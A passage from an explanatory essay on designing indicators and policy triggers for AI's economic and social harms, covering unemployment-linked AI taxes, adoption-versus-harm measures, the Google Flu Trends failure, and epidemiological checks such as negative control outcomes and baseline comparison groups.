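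The House bill could also undermine its own funding without anybody trying to manipulate it. Suppose U-4 rises to 8%, the tax goes up, and the money creates enough public jobs to bring U-4 back to 5%. The tax then returns to its lowest rate, and the programme may have to cut the jobs that brought unemployment down. PolicyRisk notes that the programme would give priority to permanent, full-time jobs, which are the hardest to fund from a tax that falls when unemployment does. Lawmakers could avoid this by calculating the tax as if people in the programme's jobs were still unemployed.

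### Automatic action or a compulsory review

Instead of starting a policy directly, a trigger could require a government to hold a review, publish its conclusions and vote on a response by a set date. The review would give experts a chance to recognise a false alarm like that of July 2024. Abraham and colleagues favour a similar role for experts in declaring the phase of an AI risk. But reviews take time. For example, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

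Which design is better depends on how often the alarm is right. Suppose a payment made by mistake wastes $20 billion, while each month of delay in a real crisis does $10 billion of damage. A review takes three months and always reaches the right answer. If four alarms in ten are real, the cost over ten alarms is the same either way:

Automatic: 6 false alarms × $20 billion = $120 billion

Review: 4 real crises × 3 months × $10 billion = $120 billion

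Automatic action is better than a compulsory review if more than four in ten alarms are real. That threshold would be lower in practice because reviewers make mistakes. Automatic action suits unemployment benefits because the Sahm rule has been right far more than four times in ten, and the benefits are easy to withdraw after a false alarm. Most indicators of AI harm have no track record, and slowing the spread of a technology could be hard to reverse. A compulsory review is better for these indicators until researchers know more about what they predict.

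Governments can also ignore reviews. A stronger version would start the policy after 60 days unless lawmakers voted to stop it. Experts would have time to object, but a deadlocked legislature could no longer block the policy by doing nothing.

### Triggers for skills, knowledge and influence

None of the five proposals has a trigger for lost skills, epistemic health or human influence over decisions. The No Child Left Behind Act, which governed American schools from 2002 to 2015, is a precedent for a trigger based on skills, though it had nothing to do with AI. A school receiving federal money for poorer pupils faced set consequences if it missed its test-score targets two years running. At first it had to let pupils transfer elsewhere, and after further failures it might have to replace its staff. In an example of Goodhart's law, some states made it easier for pupils to count as proficient,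 and investigators in Atlanta found in 2011 that teachers and principals in 44 schools had been involved in cheating.

A more modest trigger might work in medicine. American gastroenterology societies long used an adenoma detection rate of 25% as a minimum standard for colonoscopies. In the Polish study, the unassisted rate fell from above 25% to below it. A clinic could decide in advance to retrain any doctor whose unassisted rate fell below that standard. But a doctor whose true rate is 28% would still score below 25% by chance in about one in five samples of 100 patients. A rate below 25% should therefore lead to a closer look, such as a test on recorded colonoscopies, before anyone questions the doctor's competence.

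A trigger for epistemic health could use a count that doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. For example, a foundation could promise more money for local reporting if a region lost its last newspaper.

For human influence, the trigger could be a failed test like the tax office's week without AI. An office that could no longer process its cases without AI might have to hire and train enough people to pass the following year. Its managers would have an incentive to schedule the test for a quiet week, so someone else should set the date.

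### Measures that must start before the harm

Some policies would come too late if they waited for any trigger. Anthropic concedes this for its proposal to give Americans capital accounts, which hold investments on a person's behalf. It says that the accounts "must start before disruption is visible", because they need time to grow. At a return of 5% a year, a deposit of $1,000 becomes

After 5 years: $1,000 × 1.05^5 ≈ $1,276

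After 20 years: $1,000 × 1.05^20 ≈ $2,653

Anthropic places the $1,000 government accounts in its lowest tier, which describes an economy with normal unemployment, so in practice they have no trigger. It also acknowledges that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. If the government opened an account on the day its owner lost her job, she would have only the original $1,000.

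Bores similarly argues that companies would resist giving up ownership stakes once they had captured the gains. The AI Dividend would give the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price is $500 and the shares trade at $100, the warrant is worth little unless the company becomes far more valuable. If that happened, the warrants would pay out without any official declaring an emergency, although a company could also become that valuable by selling products that created jobs.

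In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), Casar warns of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression, and Common Dreams quotes his call for Congress to act now and "not wait to see if the worst-case scenario arrives". His bill would therefore start the tax and the public jobs while unemployment was low, and use the indicator only to expand them.

This reasoning could justify doing almost anything immediately, so it needs a limit. A policy has to start early if waiting would make it less effective, as with an investment account. Extended benefits don't meet that test, because an extra week's payment is worth as much to someone who needs it in 2030 whether Congress authorised it in 2026 or 2029. GovAI warns that overreacting could waste resources and that preparing too little could leave workers without support.

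Replacing the computer systems that pay the benefits would be useful in any recession, whether or not AI caused it. According to Anthropic, many American states still use old systems that could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency extensions. If they failed again, people would wait for their money even if a trigger acted on the right day. Collecting better data would also be useful whether or not AI ever caused a recession. The House bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary jobs. The bill's own trigger would miss those harms, and setting a sensible level for a trigger that caught them would require several years of earlier figures.

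## Telling a measure of harm from a measure of adoption

Anyone who attaches a policy to an indicator needs to know whether it responds to harm or only to more people using AI. This table compares one measure from each kind of case:

| Measure | What it counts | Adoption or outcome | Baseline | Comparison group | Delay | Who holds the data | Response attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents in the press | Events in which AI did harm or nearly did | Outcome, mixed with use and publicity | Earlier months, adjusted for use | None | One day (median) for deepfakes; 170 days (mean) for self-driving cars | Public database | Expert panel declares a phase (proposed) |
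| Anthropic's usage index | Claude conversations, by place and style | Adoption | Earlier editions | Other states and countries | About six weeks | Anthropic | None |
| Disempowerment potential | Claude conversations that could disempower the user | Mostly risk, with a few signs of outcomes | Earlier months | None | Weeks | Anthropic | None |
| Unemployment claims in California | Claims from AI-exposed occupations | Outcome | 2017–2019 and November 2022 | Workers in less exposed occupations | About two weeks | State agency | None |
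| Unassisted adenoma detection | Colonoscopies without AI in which the doctor finds an adenoma | Outcome | Three months before AI | None | Over three years | Clinics | None |
| Excess words | Abstracts containing words that chatbots favour | Adoption | Trend before chatbots | None | Months | Public archive | None |
| People-only coalitions | Groups of human members who can settle a vote | Adoption, unless losing votes is itself a harm | The institution before AI | None | None, once someone counts | The institution | Minimum human presence (proposed) |
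| Unemployment rate | People out of work and looking | Outcome, whatever the cause | A fixed level, such as 5.5% | None | About a week | US government | Benefits and taxes (proposed) |

The fastest measures tend to track adoption. Anthropic used to sample a single week for each edition of its index, and it published the results for the week ending 12 February 2026 on 24 March, according to PPC Land. For its June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, which lets it follow use by the hour. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, as on an average day in May. The index can detect such a change almost at once, but it can't show whether people filled in their tax returns correctly, which the tax authorities might need a year or more to find out.

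Measures closer to harm tend to be slower, partly because harm takes time to develop. The Chinese students' losses on entrance exams took about two years to emerge fully, so even a test marked the same day could not have shown their full extent sooner. Measuring the harm and publishing the results also takes time. The Polish clinics' results came out more than three years after the last colonoscopy.

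Unemployment claims are an exception. The California Policy Lab was able to release October's figures on 12 November because people who lose their jobs usually file claims soon afterwards to get benefits. A measure can be quick if someone already has a reason to record the event when it happens. AI companies have a reason to log use because they need the logs to run and bill for their products, but hardly anyone has a similar reason to record how well a doctor works without AI.

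### The doubling test

If an indicator would worsen even when AI use doubled without doing any harm, it measures adoption, at least in part.

| Measure | Would it move? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents in the press | Probably | With twice as many robotaxis on the road, more human drivers would run into one |
| Anthropic's usage index | Yes, if use doubled in one state | That state's share of conversations would rise |
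| Disempowerment potential | Yes, if the new conversations were personal | Personal topics have higher rates, even when users come to no harm |
| Unemployment claims in California | No | Nobody would have lost a job |
| Unassisted adenoma detection | No | Doctors would find as many adenomas as before |
| Excess words | Yes | More abstracts would contain "crucial" |
| People-only coalitions | Yes | An AI that took a seat and voted well would still reduce their number |
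| Unemployment rate | No | Nobody would have lost a job |

Something like this test may happen every week for disempowerment potential. Anthropic finds that personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates of disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships than in those about software. The overall rate therefore probably rises at weekends, even though Claude is no more dangerous then.

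The test misses some adoption measures. If use doubled in every state at once, no state's usage index would change, because the index compares shares. It helps to also check whether the indicator would move if the harm doubled while use stayed the same. The usage index would not, so it doesn't measure harm.

California's claims pass the doubling test only if the list of exposed occupations stays fixed. One of the tracker's two exposure measures comes from records of what people do with Claude, which Anthropic updates. If paralegals started using Claude and moved into the highly exposed group, their usual claims would count toward that group, and its total would rise without any extra layoffs. Hyman and colleagues avoid this by relying only on usage data released in February 2025. Their results didn't change when they checked them with a newer exposure measure from March 2026.

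Passing the test doesn't show that AI caused a change. The unemployment rate passes easily, and it would also rise in a banking crisis.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches as a fast proxy for illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected doctors' reports on the share of visits that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat, and published the figures one to two weeks late. Google estimated the same share with a delay of about a day.

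Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, explain how Google chose the searches for Flu Trends. An automated process compared the 50 million most common queries with the CDC's flu figures for 2003–2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. Over that period, the estimates fitted the national figures with an R² of 0.91 (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no fit). When Google began estimating new weeks, R² fell to 0.64 nationally and from 0.89 to 0.03 for New York.

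The estimates then went badly wrong twice, in the spring of 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus began to spread, and in the winter of 2012–13. Olson and colleagues give these national figures:

| | CDC | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Excess illness, spring 2009 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of visits at the peak, 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Excess illness, 2012–13 | 27.3 | 73.2 |

Excess illness here is the percentage points above the baseline, added up over the weeks of the outbreak. In spring 2009, Google's model detected about 3% of it. Google rebuilt the model that autumn, and the new version reproduced 94% of the spring excess, but Google had built it using data from that spring. In 2012–13, the new version put the peak 74% too high and three weeks late.

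Even in that season, the R² between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures was 0.90. The estimates rose and fell at about the same times as the CDC's figures but were on the wrong scale, which correlation does not measure. A researcher who validated an AI indicator by its correlation with some known harm could miss the same kind of error.

Several causes probably contributed to the failure. Among 50 million queries, some will match any seasonal pattern by chance, and Google had to weed out searches about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. A model that had partly learned to detect winter would probably miss a pandemic that began in April. Olson and colleagues suggest that search behaviour had changed, and that the later epidemics differed from the earlier ones in timing, geography and the ages of the people who fell ill. Alarming news about flu in the winter of 2012–13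 may have led healthy people to search for it. Google had also changed its search engine. By early 2012 it was suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could increase searches about flu even if flu itself had not increased.

The doctors' figures were themselves a proxy for influenza infections. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that influenza-like illness doesn't necessarily track infection with the influenza virus, since other infections also cause fevers and coughs. Google was using searches to estimate symptoms, so its estimates were two steps removed from infections.

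Google Flu Trends closed in 2015, but Kandula and Shaman (2019) defend it in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They argue that critics judged it as a replacement for official surveillance when its developers had meant it as a supplement. They also think its accuracy should be compared with that of the CDC's first figures for each week, which the agency revises as late reports come in. The average squared error of Google's estimates was 33 times that of those first figures in 2012–13 and about 2.5 times in the other seasons. Combining the searches with official figures from the previous three weeks reduced Google's error by 89% in 2012–13 and by 44% in the other seasons.

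Kandula and Shaman also conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures, but their results leave this in doubt. They report an error of 0.215 for the corrected estimates, but for the CDC's first figures they report 0.143 in one comparison and 0.301 in another. The evidence for using searches alongside official data is stronger, because adding the corrected estimates reduced the error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead by about a fifth.

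This correction was possible only because doctors kept reporting patients to the CDC. Most harms that people attribute to AI have no such official count. If an index of delegation stopped tracking the loss of skills, researchers might never notice and would have no data to correct it with.

### Adoption as denominator and early notice

Adoption measures are still essential for working out rates of harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate the trend in harm and the trend in exposure separately, then use the two to sort each problem into one of four categories. Suppose that recorded harm from some kind of AI system rises by 50%, and that the share of harms people report stays the same. The right response depends on what happened to use:

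| Change in use | Harm per use, compared with before | Category | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 | Mitigating | Keep watching, in case the safeguards fail |
| Rises by 20% | 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 | Escalating | Investigate urgently and perhaps regulate |
| Falls by 25% | 1.5 / 0.75 = 2 | Concentrating | Protect the people still affected |

The fourth category, "receding", is for problems where neither use nor harm per use is growing. Without a figure for use, nobody could tell these cases apart. But "mitigating" is too favorable a name when 50% more people are harmed. Mengesha and colleagues do not classify a problem when the plausible range for either quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 1,000 to over 100,000.

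Adoption measures can also give early warning. In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) says it aims to understand AI's economic effects as early as possible, so that researchers and policymakers have time to prepare. A rise in delegation could be a good reason to start measuring outcomes, but it would be a poor reason to start paying benefits, because nobody has shown that it predicts harm. If lawyers suddenly began handing most of their legal research to AI, a law society could test how well trainees do that research on their own. A false alarm would waste only the money spent on the test.

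For either purpose, the measure has to mean the same thing from year to year. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, recalls that early cholesterol tests were too inconsistent for researchers to compare populations. Researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after a CDC programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. Tempest-Walters wants similar standards for records of how professionals use AI. A language model would score each piece of AI advice on whether it follows the relevant policy and whether the evidence supports it. Low scores might serve as a warning of harm to patients or clients, but nobody has yet tested whether they correlate with worse outcomes.

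### Further checks on an outcome measure

An indicator that passes the doubling test may still have moved for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers can check this in several ways, which an invented example shows. In three cities, auditors take a test every year with AI switched off, looking for 100 errors planted in a set of accounts. Their firms begin to buy AI systems just after the test in Year 3. These are the average numbers of errors found:

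| City | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University town | 88 | 85 | 82 | 79 | 76 | 73 |
| Capital | 80 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 75 | 72 |
| Port | 80 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 75 | 72 |

**The trend before AI.** Scores fell in all three cities after AI arrived. In the university town, however, they had already been falling by three points a year, and at that rate the expected score in Year 6 is

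82 − 3 × 3 = 73

The observed score is also 73, so there is no excess. In the capital and the port, scores had been steady at 80, and auditors in Year 6 found eight fewer errors than expected.

This check requires several years of earlier figures, which researchers often lack. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it. That was the Polish colonoscopy study, whose three months of earlier data can't rule out an existing trend.

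**More harm with more exposure.** If AI caused the fall, firms that use it more should have larger falls. Suppose each city's firms divide into three equal groups, which all averaged 80 in Year 3. By Year 6 their scores have changed as follows, in both the capital and the port:

| Auditors' use of AI | Change in errors found |
|---|---|
| None | −2 |
| Up to 10 hours a week | −8 |
| More than 10 hours a week | −14 |

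A clear relation between dose and risk was an important part of the case against cigarettes. Tempest-Walters recalls that the work of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in the 1950s, and later follow-ups, found this relation along with a 9- to 30-fold increase in lung cancer among smokers. The US Surgeon General acted on such evidence in 1964, decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism.

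California's unemployment claims don't show such a clear gradient. Highly exposed occupations made up a slightly larger share of claims in 2023–2025 than in 2017–2019. If AI caused that increase, we might expect moderately exposed occupations to do somewhat worse than the least exposed ones. Instead, the moderately exposed share fell from 41.0% to 39.6% and the least exposed share from 31.1% to 30.2%, according to Hyman and colleagues. This is only weak evidence against an effect of AI, because the shares must add up to 100% and AI may affect only the most exposed jobs.

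**An outcome AI should not affect.** Auditors also visit warehouses to check that a company's goods really exist. Suppose they do this by hand, without AI, and that a second annual test measures how many of 100 items they count correctly. AI shouldn't affect this result, but a loss of good staff would. The changes from Year 3 to Year 6 are:

| Auditors' use of AI | Capital | Port |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
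| Up to 10 hours a week | −2 | −8 |
| More than 10 hours a week | −2 | −14 |

The port passes the first two checks but fails this one. At the firms that use AI most, auditors have become worse at a task that doesn't involve AI, by exactly as much as they have become worse at finding errors. Perhaps those firms lost their most experienced auditors to a shipping company and bought AI to help the beginners who replaced them. The loss of skill would then have caused the heavy use of AI, rather than resulted from it.

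In the capital, results in the warehouse fell by the same two points everywhere. Something unrelated to AI, such as longer working hours, may have made all auditors slightly worse. Subtracting those two points from the average fall in errors found leaves an effect of six points, not eight:

−8 − (−2) = −6

Epidemiologists call the warehouse test a negative control outcome. For the Polish clinics, a suitable one might be the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor reaches the far end of the colon, since the AI only marks growths on the screen. If that share had also fallen, a change in the patients or in working conditions would be a more likely explanation than deskilling. But researchers must choose the outcome carefully. If using AI made auditors less attentive in general, their counting would get worse too, and researchers would wrongly conclude that AI was not the cause.

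**Results when AI is withdrawn.** Auditors at the firms in the capital that use AI most find only 66 errors in Year 6. A software supplier then goes bankrupt, and half of these firms lose their AI systems for a year. In Year 7 their auditors find 74 errors, while auditors at the firms that kept AI still find 66. Since the firms did not choose to give up AI, the recovery is good evidence that using it had lowered their auditors' scores.

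If the auditors had not recovered their skill, the result would have been harder to interpret, because AI might never have caused the loss, or the loss might have been permanent. Withdrawal also differs from an unassisted test, in which people work without AI for only an hour or so. Seeing whether practice restores a skill takes months of work without AI.

### Recording exposure and outcome for the same person

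The results from the port were misleading partly because they were averages for whole firms, whose staff had changed. If researchers had followed individual auditors instead, the apparent effect of AI might have disappeared. For example, they might have found that everyone who stayed from Year 3 to Year 6 went from 80 errors to 78, however much they used AI.

In April 2026, Parikh and colleagues proposed collecting this kind of record for health. Population health studies already ask people about diet, exercise and screen time, and follow many of them for years. If the same studies also asked about AI, researchers would know each person's exposure to AI and their health outcomes. Asking only whether people use AI would not be enough, so Parikh and colleagues want to record what access people have, which tools they use, how often and how long they use them, for what purpose, and how much they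 depend on them.

One worked example is a study of chatbots and depression. Researchers would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, record their chatbot use over 12 months and count new depressive episodes. They would also record each participant's initial mental health, family circumstances, friendships and social media use, because teenagers prone to depression may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. People are poor at estimating their own use of technology, so the study would check participants' answers against their phone logs. Even then, the company might replace the chatbot's underlying model halfway through the year, so participants would have had two different exposures under one name.

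AI companies have better records of use, but only for people who use their products. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such records to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. Anthropic's survey for the June edition of its index comes close to what they propose, because it links respondents' answers to their use of Claude. But it excludes non-users, and its outcomes are respondents' opinions. About 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American employment.

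The proposal would work best for harms that come from a person's own use of AI, and would help less in studying whether graduates find first jobs. A graduate may fail to find work because employers use AI, even if she has never used it herself, so a study would need to record how exposed to AI the jobs she applied for were. Parikh and colleagues call this kind of exposure ambient, and suggest studying it by comparing places with different rules, or one place before and after its rules change.

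### The disappearing comparison group

All of these comparisons need people with little or no exposure to AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. In the capital, auditors at the heaviest-using firms lost 14 points and those at firms without AI lost two, so the estimated effect of heavy use is

−14 − (−2) = −12

Suppose researchers arrive a few years later, when every firm uses AI at least a little. They can compare heavy users only with light users, who have lost skill too:

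−14 − (−8) = −6

The estimate is half as large, although the heavy users have lost just as much skill as before. Once every firm uses AI heavily, there will be no difference between firms left to measure. A study at that point might conclude that AI has no effect on skill, even though all the auditors are 14 points worse than they used to be.

The number of non-users in surveys will shrink too. Parikh and colleagues use a national survey of 1,163 American adults, 43% of whom didn't use generative AI for any personal purpose. If that share fell to 2%, the number of non-users in a survey of the same size would fall from about 500 to

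1,163 × 0.02 ≈ 23

That is far too few for a reliable comparison, and the remaining non-users would probably also be unusual. In the same survey, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Health and income also vary with education, so a simple comparison of users and non-users already mixes the effects of AI with those of schooling. The few people who still avoid AI in ten years may differ from everyone else in ways that are harder to adjust for, and even they will have ambient exposure.

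Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a baseline from records kept for another purpose. Excess words work as a measure because PubMed stores abstracts written before chatbots. Similarly, California has unemployment claims going back to 2017. But researchers can't now test how well auditors in 2022 found errors without AI.

For skills and habits of judgement, researchers therefore have to measure the baseline while some people are still unexposed. It is already too late for many programmers, but not for occupations and countries where few people use AI. Employers and schools that are about to introduce it are in the best position to do this. A school system that plans to give pupils an AI maths tutor next autumn could test them this spring, in maths and in a subject the tutor doesn't cover, and ask each pupil how much they already use chatbots. If it then gave the tutor to a randomly chosen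 half of its schools a year before the rest, it would also have a comparison group for that year.
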